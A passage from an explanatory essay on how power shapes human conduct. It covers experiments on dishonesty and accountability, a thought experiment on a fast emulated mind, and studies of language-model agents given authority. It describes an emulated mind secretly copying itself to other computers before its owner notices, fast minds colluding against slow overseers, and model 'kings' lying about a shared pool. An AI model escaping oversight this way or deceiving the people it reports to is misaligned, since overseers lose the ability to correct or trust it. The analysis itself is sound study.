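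Denmark, one of the world's least corrupt countries, shows the opposite pattern. For *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues asked students at the University of Copenhagen to guess the results of dice rolls for money. The students saw each result before they reported their guess, so no one could prove that they had lied. Those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others.

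The Danish students who cared most about pay were less honest and preferred the private sector, where they could earn more. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between hypothetical jobs at different wages, higher public wages attracted more dishonest candidates. So different public offices can attract different kinds of people. Ruth's permit office would appeal to people who wanted bribes if it were known for them, but more to people who wanted to do the work if the pay was modest and bribes were rare.

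Not everyone who wants an office gets it, and the Indian nurses cheated much less than the students. Elections may select people in another way. Janezic and Gallego (2020), in *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians*, offered Spanish mayors a report that they could receive only if they said a coin had landed heads. Nobody could tell whether a particular mayor had lied, but researchers can estimate how many did. If 70 out of 100 mayors claimed heads, for example, about 50 would have tossed heads and about 20 would have lied.

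A large share of the mayors lied, and those from the two major parties lied more, according to a summary by Janezic and Gallego. Mayors who told the truth were also less likely to win re-election. The re-election result is uncertain, because many of the mayors who claimed heads had really flipped heads, and a critique on the blog erikgahner.dk challenges the paper's statistics. If the result is right, voters sometimes keep dishonest mayors in office.

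According to *A Perspective on Research on Dishonesty*, experiments that assign roles at random miss this sorting. That is a serious weakness for predicting how officials behave, but an advantage for predicting how power would affect an ordinary person who hadn't sought it.

### Does power amplify character?

Many psychologists think power has no single effect on conduct because it brings out traits a person already has. In an influential test of this idea published in 2001, Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh distinguished communal people, who attend to others' needs without expecting a return, from exchange-oriented people, who keep track of what they give and get.

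In one experiment, each student sat in either a professor's chair behind a desk or a guest's chair, then chose some tasks from a set and left the rest for another student. In the professor's chair, exchange-oriented students left more of the work to the other person, while communal students took on more themselves. Everyone had the same control over the tasks, so the chair could only have acted as a reminder of power. Studies using such subtle reminders have often failed to replicate, so the result needs support from stronger methods.

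Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported two studies in 2012 that measured moral identity, which is how much traits such as being fair, caring and honest matter to a person's self-image. In the laboratory study, 102 students wrote about either having power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning a cash prize, but if the group took too many, nobody would get anything.

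Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. Similarly, in a survey of 173 working adults, people who felt more powerful reported more self-serving conduct at work if they had a weak moral identity, but not if they had a strong one. The researchers thought power affected how readily people noticed the moral side of a choice. But the survey relied on self-reports, and people who value being moral may be less willing to admit misconduct.

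These results differ from a general rise in selfishness. A simple equation separates the two:

selfishness = *a* + *b* × power + *c* × character + *d* × power × character

Power is 1 for people who have it and 0 for people who don't. Character is 1 for someone with a strong moral identity and −1 for someone with a weak one. The change that power causes in a person of average character is *b*, the effect of character without power is *c*, and the amount by which power changes that effect is *d*. If character made no difference to students who wrote about an ordinary day, the laboratory results fit *a* = 6.5, *b* = 0, *c* = 0 and *d* = −1. Comparing only the averages of the two groups would therefore have shown no effect of power.

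The Swiss experiment on leaders found nearly the reverse. Honest leaders took less at first, but gaining power made both honest and dishonest leaders more selfish, with no sign that it amplified the difference between them. The experiment is better evidence than a writing task because its stakes were real, although the larger temptation may have moved everyone in the same direction.

Four of the studies by Kim and Guinote tested whether power strengthened the link between dominance and misconduct. Three found no sign that it did, including the two that assigned power at random. In the survey about Covid-19 rules, dominance predicted rule-breaking among people with authority at work but not among those without it, though the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. Kim and Guinote suggest that dominant people already act on their wishes without power, so having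 it changes their behavior less.

None of these experiments was large enough to settle the matter. A test of whether power affects two halves of a sample differently is half as precise as a test of its average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people. Small studies will often miss real amplification, and those that find it will tend to overestimate it.

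Schmid Mast and colleagues cite further evidence of an average shift, a 1998 meta-analysis in which power correlated at 0.29 with negative evaluations of others (a *d* of about 0.6 for groups of equal size). Harsh ratings of subordinates are a real harm of power, although they aren't the same as cheating or cruelty. Schmid Mast and colleagues also describe research in which people prompted to think about power saw more of their own traits in others, including dishonesty. A dishonest manager might therefore become surer that everyone else cheats, which would give him an excuse to do the same.

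In a different version of the amplification claim, Guinote and Chen (2018) argue in *Power as Active Self* that power magnifies the "active self", meaning whichever parts of a person's self-image, goals and feelings are active at the time. A charitable person could therefore behave selfishly in a job that keeps competitive goals active. This theory fits the mixed results better than the idea that power simply reveals character, but it is harder to refute, because one can usually name a goal that explains what someone did. To test it fairly, researchers would have to specify in advance which goal a situation will activate.

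Dishonest people tend to behave worse than others with or without power, but it is much less certain that power widens the gap.

### Opportunity or responsibility

People can also understand the same position in different ways. Kai Sassenberg and colleagues introduced the distinction between power as an opportunity and power as a responsibility. Daniel could see the rota as his chance to have every Saturday off, or as a duty to make sure nobody works too many nights in a row. Which view power holders take also seems to matter for how accurately they read others.

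In research published in 2012, Sassenberg and colleagues found that people were more attracted to power when they saw it as an opportunity. This is a problem for anyone who fills posts by asking for volunteers, because people who see power as a prize will be over-represented if those who see it as a burden stay away. Later work by the same group found that people who thought of their power as a responsibility showed physical signs of feeling more threatened by a demanding task. Seeing power as a responsibility may therefore make it less pleasant, which would weaken the good mood that seems to explain some of power's effects.

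Leigh Tost and Hana Johnson (2019) argued that control over subordinates can itself create a sense of responsibility for them. They found that people with this control could become more concerned for their subordinates, particularly when they felt some solidarity with them.

One of Kim and Guinote's experiments points the same way. They gave 72 students the role of art gallery manager and 69 the role of assistant, and told the managers that their evaluations would determine how much their assistants could win. Managers rated various dishonest shortcuts as slightly less acceptable than assistants did. When the researchers instead asked people to recall having power, this made no difference to their honesty. Kim and Guinote suggest that the managers felt responsible, but didn't measure this. The managers also believed that their answers to a leadership questionnaire had earned them the role,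 and may have wanted to live up to it.

A sense of responsibility doesn't guarantee good conduct either. A ruler who feels responsible for a whole nation may override people's objections because he believes he is acting for their own good, and several of the proposed signs of hubris syndrome would fit him. The experiments measured concern for subordinates and small acts of dishonesty, so they provide little evidence about harm people do out of a sense of duty.

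### Power that people think is deserved

Power is legitimate when people accept that its holder gained it fairly and has a right to use it. In four experiments published in 2008, Joris Lammers, Adam Galinsky and colleagues compared legitimate and illegitimate power. Participants recalled an experience, saw words related to power, or took on roles. Powerful people were more willing than powerless people to act, negotiate and take risks when power was legitimate, but when it was illegitimate, powerless people were at least as willing.

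Power doesn't always embolden people, partly because those who know that others resent their authority have a reason to be careful. Their subordinates also have a reason to resist. Boldness can lead to good or bad conduct. A manager whose staff accept her authority may speak up about an unsafe ward because she feels secure, and may interrupt them for the same reason.

Other studies suggest that legitimacy has mixed effects. In the disputed experiments on hypocrisy, people who felt entitled to their power judged themselves more leniently than they judged others, while people who felt unentitled judged themselves more harshly. But people who hold power illegitimately seem more inclined to look for threats. Schmid Mast and colleagues cite research in which high-status people paid particular attention to negative information that fitted stereotypes when their status was illegitimate. A usurper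 may be less complacent than an elected leader but more suspicious, so it is hard to choose between them on psychological grounds alone, though there are better reasons to prefer the elected leader, including that people can vote against her.

### Having to answer for it

How well accountability restrains people with power depends on what they have to justify. Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau (2013) studied decisions in which people could benefit from taking risks with others' money. People with power made more self-serving decisions. Having to justify how they had reached a decision restrained them, but having to answer only for the outcome did not.

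The earlier example of an executive who gains from a bad project shows why. Her project had a 40% chance of making money, which would have made her decision look wise. If she had to explain her reasoning before anyone knew the result, a competent board could see that she expected the company to lose money on average. Judging executives only by results would also punish those who took sensible risks and were unlucky.

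Other people can also restrain a power holder directly. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior* reports a laboratory study in which people were more honest when power was more evenly balanced. One explanation it offers is that they feared punishment from the people receiving their offers. An audience may matter even without that threat. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* found that arousing people's desire for power made them more generous, but the effect depended on social presence. People who want power tend to care about their reputation, so they can benefit as much from being seen to give as from taking.

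The most useful evidence about officials comes from Brazil, where mayors could serve only two terms in a row. Starting in 2003, the federal government chose towns by lottery and sent auditors to check how they spent federal money. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used the audit reports from 476 towns and found that first-term mayors, who could run again, misappropriated 27% less than second-term mayors, who could not.

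The lottery decided which towns the auditors visited, but not which mayors were in their second term. Second-term mayors had already won twice, so they may have been more skilled politicians, and they had four more years to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and with first-term mayors who had earlier experience in office. The difference in corruption remained, so neither skill nor practice seems to explain it fully.

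The gap was larger in towns where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption. Where courts and the press already restrain mayors in both terms, the prospect of an election has less effect on their behavior.

The Italian evidence seems to conflict with this, since public contracts cost more when mayors stayed in office longer. Both results could be right, because the chance of another term gives a mayor a reason to behave, but winning it gives him more time to build relations with favoured contractors. A term limit breaks up those relations, but it also creates a last term in which voters can't punish him by voting him out. Auditors and courts avoid this trade-off because they can act at any time.

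The 27% difference probably tells us little about the mayors' characters. A mayor who steals in his second term may have wanted to steal in his first but thought it too risky. The same is true of the diplomats in New York, who began to obey the parking rules once the city could take their number plates. But while a power holder is restrained, that restraint may matter as much to the people under him as virtue would.

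### Ranking the factors

Much of this evidence comes from brief experiments. *Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 339 studies of how power affects people's attitudes and conduct towards others. In 82% of them, researchers manipulated power, usually for a short time. Only 16.5% measured power that people already had, and some of those measured only how powerful people felt. Studies of people in real positions of power should therefore count for more than their number suggests.

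| Factor | Strength of evidence that it affects conduct | Does it depend on other people? |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Strongest: real officials changed their conduct when voters or the police had a hold over them | Entirely |
| Honesty before gaining power | Fairly strong: it predicted nurses' absences and leaders' first choices | Not at the moment of choice |
| Seeing power as a responsibility | Suggestive: a few experiments, mostly short | Partly |
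| Power amplifying good or bad character | Mixed: some studies find it and better ones do not | Not directly |
| Legitimacy | Weak: it affects boldness more clearly than decency | Partly |

The table leaves out selection because it affects who gets power rather than how a given person behaves once they have it. Selection could still matter more than anything in the table to a country choosing its officials, since honest people need less watching in office.

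Accountability is the factor with the best evidence, and also the easiest to lose. It requires people who can find out what the power holder did, understand it in time to act, and impose a penalty. If any of these is missing, the others have little effect. Voters who learn of a theft after a mayor's final term can't vote him out, and an auditor who can't follow the accounts won't find the theft.

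Legitimacy and responsibility also depend on other people, though less obviously. A ruler can keep believing he deserves his position long after his subjects have stopped agreeing, especially if nobody dares to tell him. A sense of responsibility can also survive without supervision, but part of it comes from colleagues who expect fair treatment and complain when they don't get it. If Daniel could control the rota for life whatever his colleagues thought, he might still protect their weekends out of habit and affection. The experiments on responsibility were too short to show how long that would last.

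## How much power would speed give a human-level mind?

If Daniel's hospital could run an emulation of him at 1,000 times human speed, the emulated Daniel would live through 40 years of managing the rota in about two weeks. He may not hold much power during those years, though, because he might just have more time to think about things that other people control.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of mind a speed superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that such a mind can do what a human does, but faster. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all. The emulated Daniel would have only speed. He could do a year's thinking about a problem in a morning, but a thousand years of his thought might not produce a theorem that took a great mathematician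 a month.

Nobody knows how fast an emulation could run. The reading-group guide puts electronic components at about ten million times the speed of neurons, but a computer needs many operations to simulate a single neuron. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations that approach the size of a human brain, though with simplified neurons. It reports that the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the rate at which processors can exchange data, so faster processors alone might not help much. Robin Hanson, an economist who studies how an economy of emulations might work, told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that emulations would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, but this forecast could easily be wrong.

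### What a speed factor means in practice

Subjective time, the time the emulation experiences, is calendar time multiplied by the speed factor. The table shows this calculation for three situations.

| | Speed factor 10 | Speed factor 1,000 | Speed factor 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a ten-minute wait for a reply feels | 1 hour 40 minutes | 7 days | 19 years |
| Subjective time between weekly inspections | 10 weeks | 19 years | 19,000 years |
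| Calendar time that a subjective four-year term takes | 21 weeks | 35 hours | 2 minutes |

At a speed factor of 10, Daniel could still work with ordinary colleagues, though he would find them tedious. At 1,000, a sentence that takes six seconds to say would last 100 minutes for him, so he would probably read messages instead of listening.

The inspections matter because accountability is the clearest restraint on officials. A weekly inspector would review 19 years of Daniel's decisions at each visit. Terms of office have a similar problem, since laws set them in calendar time. A four-year term would last 4,000 years for Daniel. To limit him to four years of his own experience, the hospital would have to decide whether to reappoint him every day and a half.

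### What speed adds

Speed gives Daniel more time to prepare for each decision. If a union representative takes ten minutes to answer an email, he has a week to plan his response to whatever she might say. The extra time would help him find weaknesses in her argument, but he still wouldn't know what she has privately agreed with her members.

It also lets him finish more work, though not as much more as the speed factor suggests. Kevin Kelly, a critic whose view *Superintelligence 6* summarises, thinks that faster thought can't speed up progress very much because slower processes soon become the bottleneck. Suppose designing a new rota system takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for other people to answer questions. The calendar time needed is

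(90 ÷ speed factor) + 10

At human speed the project takes 100 days. It takes 19 days at a speed factor of 10, about 10.1 at 1,000, and almost exactly 10 at a million. Beyond a certain point, extra speed hardly changes when the project ends, but at 1,000 Daniel would experience 90 days of thinking and 27 years of waiting.

*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a person running at ten times human speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but that would be true only if web pages also loaded ten times faster. The writer Gwern points out in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* that at 365 times human speed, a page that loads in one second would seem to take more than six minutes.

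But Daniel could work on other projects while he waited, as Gwern also notes. In those 27 years he could do the thinking for about 110 such projects, redesigning the rotas of 110 hospitals in ten calendar days. When work depends on slow people, speed would help him run many projects at once more than it would help him finish any one quickly.

Speed is most useful in a race. Gwern thinks that some firms, such as hedge funds, would pay millions for a year's head start on their competitors. If Daniel noticed a coming shortage of nurses and hired every temporary nurse in the region before anyone at other hospitals had read the news, those hospitals would have to come to him for staff. His speed would give him power because he would control something they needed. But he could do this only if his hospital let him sign contracts and spend its money.

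### Who depends on whom?

Like the manager who picks staff for a prestigious project, Daniel would have power only over those who wanted something from him and couldn't easily get it elsewhere. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, pointed out that such dependence usually runs in both directions, which he expressed in two equations:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

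power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Daniel's speed would give him power over the hospital to the extent that the hospital came to rely on work only he could do. But he would also rely on the hospital for the computer he ran on and its electricity.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts a world where emulations have speed without power. Employers train an emulation for a job and then copy it as often as they like. Hanson told MIT IDE that wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of an emulation's existence. Emulations would do nearly all the work, and humans would have to retire because they could not compete. But humans would collectively be rich, own much of the wealth, and quickly get richer.

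Emerson's equations explain how this could happen. If anyone can run a copy of Daniel, the hospital may depend on having a Daniel without depending on any particular one. Speed also costs money. According to Gizmodo, Hanson estimates that doubling an emulation's speed would double the cost of its hardware. Whoever ran one Daniel at 1,000 times human speed would therefore have to pay about as much as for 1,000 Daniels at normal speed.

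The forecast depends heavily on copying being cheap. If the law allowed only one Daniel, his work might be worth a fortune, but the money would go to his employer unless he could own property.

Whoever owned the hardware could also slow Daniel down or switch him off, and his speed would be no help once he was off. Before then, it might help a great deal. If he needed two weeks of subjective time to copy himself secretly to another company's computers, he could finish in 20 minutes at 1,000 times human speed, perhaps before the owner noticed anything wrong. He would then depend much less on the hospital.

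The weaker side of a relationship can also reduce the imbalance, and Emerson described four ways to do so. If the hospital became too dependent on Daniel, it could learn to live with a worse rota, or find another scheduler. It could also give him praise and standing that he came to value, so he had more to lose by upsetting people. Finally, it could join other hospitals in refusing to host him except on agreed terms, leaving him nowhere else to go. But all four would take calendar time. If the hospital spent two months finding a replacement, Daniel would have about 160 years to make himself harder to replace.

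### Advising, controlling and working in isolation

Daniel's power would depend mostly on his job. As an adviser, he might suggest rotas to a human manager. If she could check his reasoning and reject his suggestions, he would have little power, though he could still persuade her.

She might become unable to check Daniel's work. Overnight, he could spend 500 subjective days preparing a report that she had an hour to read. She would have to rely on his summary, and he could leave out whatever he didn't want her to consider. If she had no other source of advice, he would control something she needed even though he still had no authority. A second adviser who was just as fast would reduce that dependence more than extra reading time would.

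If Daniel directly controlled the rota, pay and promotions, he would have power in the ordinary sense, and speed would let him use it on far more people. A human manager with 80 staff may be too busy to notice one of them. The emulated Daniel could spend an hour of his own time on each of 10,000 nurses in ten calendar hours. He could use the time to find out who was exhausted, or to find out who had complained about him and give them the worst shifts.

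Human rulers can't supervise thousands of people in detail, so they have to delegate. Their deputies may refuse an order or carry it out half-heartedly, which gives other people some protection. A fast mind would need fewer deputies for work it could do through a computer.

A fast human-level mind would still need people or machines for physical work. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines AI systems that have no bodies and work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks the lack of a body would not necessarily stop them from controlling things, because they could operate robots, and people already do plenty of work for others they have never met. However, Daniel's nurses would follow his instructions only as long as they were willing to, or afraid not to.

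Daniel would have the least power if the hospital sealed him off to work on a single task. Gwern compares this to a fictional chamber in which a year passes for every day outside. Nobody can leave early, and nothing can get in or out. He thinks it would resemble a maximum-security prison and be surprisingly useless for most research. A researcher might have to wait a year for a reply to one email, and a group could waste months on an idea that any outsider would have called silly.

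Inside, Daniel could not reward or punish anybody. He might gain some power when the task ended, if the hospital urgently needed his answer and he could withhold or alter it. The hospital could limit that power by giving the same task to several isolated emulations and comparing their answers, unless they all made the same mistake.

### Would a fast mind feel powerful?

Daniel could have good reasons to feel powerful. He would have an answer ready before anyone finished asking the question, and no human could keep up with him in an argument or a negotiation. If thousands of nurses depended on his decisions, he would be right to think he had a lot of control over their lives.

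He could have equally good reasons to feel powerless. In most organisations, people with less power wait for people with more. Daniel would be waiting nearly all the time, even for colleagues who thought they were answering at once. If he asked for more memory and his employer approved it the next morning, he would feel as if he had waited well over a year. He could not go home, and he would know that somebody could switch him off.

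Both feelings would be accurate, because someone can have great power over others and also depend heavily on them. Emerson similarly argues that when two people depend equally on each other, their power does not cancel out, since each can still profoundly influence the other. Daniel's feelings might therefore depend on whether he was thinking about the nurses whose weekends he controlled or the people who controlled his computer. Rank is only a rough guide to how powerful people feel, so two emulations with the same job could easily differ in how powerful they felt.

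Much would also depend on whether Daniel could choose his own speed. Gwern notes that an emulation with nothing to do could slow down to human speed. If Daniel could do that, he could make a ten-minute wait feel like ten minutes. If his employer set the speed, every delay would remind him that someone else controlled even how long his days felt.

### One fast mind or many

Daniel's advantage over another mind depends on the ratio of their speed factors. An emulation with a speed factor of 1,000 runs 1,000 times as fast as a human, as fast as another emulation at 1,000, and a tenth as fast as one at 10,000.

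Equally fast minds could watch each other in a way that humans couldn't. If another emulation inspected Daniel's work once a week as the two of them experienced time, the inspections would be about ten minutes apart for humans. Other fast schedulers could also compete with him, which would make the hospital less dependent on him.

Fast minds would do less to protect slow people if they worked together. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses" with 50 million members who take ten cognitive actions for every one that humans take, and he treats it as a serious danger to every other country. Hanson also imagines huge numbers of fast minds, but his are emulations that compete for work and stay poor. The two outcomes differ partly because of whether the fast minds act together. Poor emulations would have an obvious reason to do so, because they would be much harder to replace if they refused to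 work as a group. At 1,000 times human speed, they could do a month of strike planning in 43 minutes.

Copies of one person might find it especially easy to cooperate. *Superintelligence 5* lists well-aligned goals among the advantages of duplicating digital minds. Such goals would be useful in a team but possibly a weakness in an inspector. A copy of Daniel would know exactly how he might cheat but might also sympathise with his reasons, so an emulation of someone else would probably be a safer inspector.

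Distance would limit how closely the fastest minds could watch each other. A signal at the speed of light would take about 0.13 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth and return by the shortest route over the surface. That would feel like about two minutes to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, and about 37 hours to one running a million times faster. Hanson expects emulations to gather in a few very dense cities, where the delays would be much shorter.

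An inspector who discovered that Daniel was abusing his position would also need a way to stop him. If only the hospital's human managers could do that, and they took a day to respond, Daniel could carry on for almost three more years of his own time. Equally fast minds could stop him much sooner if they had the authority to suspend him, but the hospital would then have to trust them with that power.

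## How do language models behave when they are given authority?

Researchers cannot yet test whether power would corrupt an emulated Daniel, but they can test language models, the closest existing systems to imitated human minds. Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of human writing. That writing includes novels, memoirs and news reports about powerful people, so the models can imitate a fair boss or a corrupt minister in convincing detail.

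But imitating how people write is different from copying a brain. According to the approach-inhibition theory, power affects people through motivational systems that respond to reward and threat. Language models lack those systems, so a model might behave well in power only for that reason, or behave badly because it is repeating what it had read about bad rulers.

A great advantage of studying models is that a researcher can give a model authority in one run and withhold it in the next, so selection can't explain a difference between the two. Opportunity and change remain possible explanations, as does a third that matters less with people. The description of a powerful role may prompt the model to act out a familiar script.

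### Guards and prisoners

The problem of scripts is clearest in *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment that took its setting from the Stanford prison experiment. One agent (a model acting in a role) played a guard, and another played a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations with five models but analysed only three of the models, because the other two confused the roles too often.

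The guard agent was more abusive than the prisoner agent in almost every set-up, and abuse appeared even when the researchers gave neither agent a personality. Telling the guard to be abusive raised the share of toxic messages by about 25 percentage points, while telling it to be respectful lowered it by about 12.

A model playing a guard with no assigned personality could still be imitating the brutal guards common in fiction. To separate the effect of power from that of imitation, the experiment would have needed agents with conflicting goals but equal power, such as flatmates arguing over chores. There was little sign that abuse grew with time in the role, since it usually stayed level or peaked early, but each conversation lasted only 19 messages.

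### Kings who empty the pool

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, included the missing comparison. Four agents, all running the same model, shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled before the next round, up to a maximum of $120, so together they could take $60 every round without shrinking it. If they left less than $12, the pool collapsed. Each agent's payoff in a round was

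payoff = (amount the agent took ÷ 3) + (amount left in the pool ÷ 4)

An agent gained 33 cents by taking a dollar from the pool and 25 cents by leaving it there, but leaving it also gave the other three agents 25 cents each and helped the pool recover.

In the equal version of the game, everyone chose at the same time and could take up to $30 from a shared pool. In another version, one agent was a boss, who had the same $30 limit but chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In a third, one agent was a king, who also chose last but could take everything that remained. In the final version, the king told the others how large the pool was and could lie about it.

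Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. The table shows how many of the five runs ended with the pool having lasted all 12 rounds, for five models from OpenAI and one from Meta (Llama).

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who could lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
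| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is good evidence that the words "king" and "peasant" do not explain these results. When Borah replaced them with "Agent D" and "Agent A" for two of the models, GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool in about one round and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five runs. The models could still have been acting out the role of a ruler, though, because an agent that moves last and may take everything is recognisably an absolute ruler even without the title.

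The king could easily have done more damage only because it had more opportunity, since nobody else could take more than $30. The boss is a fairer comparison. With equal power, GPT-5 agents took about $15 each until the last round. As boss, GPT-5 took about $30 in every round while its workers took about $9 each.

GPT-5 may have taken more as boss because it was shown its workers' choices first, rather than because the position made it greedy. The three workers had left room for it to take more, and agents who chose simultaneously lacked that information. Together, the boss and workers took about $57, just under the $60 that the pool could replace. An ordinary GPT-5 agent might also have taken $30 if it had been told that the others would take $9 each. Borah could test this by showing an ordinary agent those choices before it decided.

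Across the six models in the table, the kings who could lie misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. They usually understated it, which could lead the peasants to take less. Ordinary agents never announced the size of the pool, so this result cannot show that power made the models less honest.

Some of the kings were also too destructive for greed to explain their behaviour well. GPT-4o-mini typically took about $73 in the first round and destroyed the pool, which earned the king about $25. With equal power, each GPT-4o-mini agent earned about $258 over the whole game. In a separate test, the same model nearly always recognised that a sustainable strategy would pay better over several rounds, but it did not apply this when it played the king.

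Most of the kings who destroyed the pool in this game did so within a few rounds, so power did not gradually corrupt them. GPT-4o's king took about $15 a round until the eleventh, then about $75 in the twelfth, and wrote that the pool no longer needed to be preserved for future rounds. The peasants reasoned in the same way. The approaching end of the game explains the king's behaviour better than growing greed does, although comparing only the beginning with the end might suggest greed. A final term may similarly explain the conduct of some Brazilian mayors.

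### Dictators who share

Other models were generous when they had complete power over a sum of money. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game ten times with each of ten wordings of the instructions. Most models usually gave away half the money, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Llama often gave away most of it. Alibaba's Qwen was more inclined to keep it.

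These results count against the idea that authority automatically makes models act selfishly, but they are weak evidence of kindness. The money was imaginary, and a model may have learned that an equal split is the respectable answer. The models' choices also depended heavily on wording, which makes them a poor guide to character. Gemini gave away much more when the instructions called the currency "BTC" than when they called it "Bitcoin", and several models became more generous when the researchers added the standing instructions that DeepSeek wrote for its own chatbot.

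Einwiller and colleagues also had no condition without power. They could have added one by having the same models play the ultimatum game.

The task may explain more of the difference between these dictators and Borah's kings than power does. The kings were given a payoff formula and had several rounds to plan for, while the dictators only had to divide a sum. The two studies also used mostly different models. To compare the tasks, researchers would have to give both to the same model, with the same instructions about whether to pursue its own gain.

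### Managers who never lose an election

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied authority that other agents could take away. Five agents each received 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60% and paid out equally to everyone, so each token returned only 0.32 tokens to the agent who contributed it. The group did best if everyone gave everything, but each agent could earn more by giving nothing.

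Over twelve experiments, the researchers added messages, a manager, wages for the manager, secrecy about punishments, and elections. The manager could see what each agent contributed and spend tokens to reward or punish them. The researchers tested 136 combinations of six models and various rules, running each combination two to five times.

Being able to send messages seems to explain most of the increase in cooperation that Seyedin and colleagues attribute to managers. The agents with a manager could also send messages. Grok agents contributed something in 16% of cases with neither a manager nor messages, 95% with messages alone, and 100% with both. Qwen agents contributed in 62% of cases with messages alone and in between 56% and 76% when they also had a manager.

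These figures describe how a manager affects other agents. The experiment with wages is better evidence of how agents behave when they want power. When the job paid nothing extra, only Qwen and Anthropic's Claude offered private deals for votes. When it paid five tokens a round, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek's model also did, though much less often. GPT-4o offered no deals in either case.

The researchers told every agent to maximise its own earnings, so an agent that campaigned harder for a paid job was doing what they had asked. Some of the deals were also fairly innocent. In one, Claude asked for a vote and promised to reward agents who cooperated, which a human candidate could do in public. Of the deals the researchers could follow to the end, managers broke 33% and voters broke 39%, so there is no sign that holding office made agents less reliable.

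The groups held elections every five rounds. In groups where all five agents ran the same model, the first elected manager never lost power in a total of 27 elections. In groups that mixed models, managers lost 4 of 48 elections.

These managers could win without rigging the vote, because the agent with the most votes won and the opposition usually split. With five voters, a manager who receives two votes wins if the other three go to three different candidates. Copies of one model may also have had little reason to prefer one candidate to another. The game lasted 20 rounds, which is too short to support the researchers' claim that the manager stays in power "indefinitely".

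Secrecy had smaller effects. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok kept all their promises about contributions when the manager punished agents openly, but broke between 2% and 4.3% of those promises when punished agents did not know who had punished them. Five agents playing 20 rounds in five runs could make no more than 500 promises, so 2% is at most ten broken promises. The result fits the human evidence on accountability, but the researchers warn against relying on differences of a few percentage points.

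None of these comparisons isolates how holding authority affects an agent. That would require comparing the same agent's promises and contributions before and after it became manager, under the same rules about messages and pay.

Groups of models can also do better with a leader. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes another study in which groups of GPT-4 agents that elected a leader preserved a shared resource for longer than groups without one. Much of the damage in Borah's game may therefore have come from the king's unlimited right to take, rather than from having a leader.

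### Corruption in simulated governments

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), Vedanta and Kumaraguru gave agents much more elaborate roles. Each agent represented an office or institution, such as a president, a treasury or a court, in one of three invented governments. The "communist" government concentrated executive power and planned the economy centrally. The "socialist" one had an elected parliament and gave labour organisations a formal role in policy. The "federal" one separated the branches of government, as the United States does.

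The researchers ran 180 simulations with six models. A seventh model searched the transcripts, in 28,112 segments, for abuses such as bribery, favouritism and blocked audits. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment contained a sufficiently serious abuse. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed. Each figure is based on 8 to 12 runs.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
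|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8b | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2b | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4b | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9b | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails nearly every time. That exception excludes much of the evidence against their conclusion. Under the socialist template, failure rates ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the model, a wider range than any single model showed across the three governments. The conclusion rests mainly on GPT-5-mini and Claude, and even these two models' failure rates are imprecise. Claude's rate under the federal template was measured at 80% but could plausibly be from 44% to 98%.

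Counting a run as a failure after one bad segment also makes longer runs look worse. The average run had about 156 segments. If each segment independently had a 0.5% chance of containing an abuse, 54% of runs of that length would fail, compared with 79% of runs twice as long. The three governments had 21 to 28 agents, and Vedanta and Kumaraguru acknowledge that differences in transcript length can affect the results.

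It is also hard to tell whether authority corrupted the agents or they were writing a story about corruption. One passage the researchers cite as an example of bribery describes black-market syndicates paying off transport officers. This depicts a corrupt country but does not necessarily show an agent abusing its own position.

GPT-5-mini showed a broadly similar pattern after the researchers removed the names of the three systems from its instructions. Political labels are therefore a less likely explanation, although removing the word "communist" may change little if agents are still called the Politburo and the General Secretary. The study had no condition without authority, so its results can be used to compare ways of organising power but not to measure the effect of power itself.

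### What would a proper test need?

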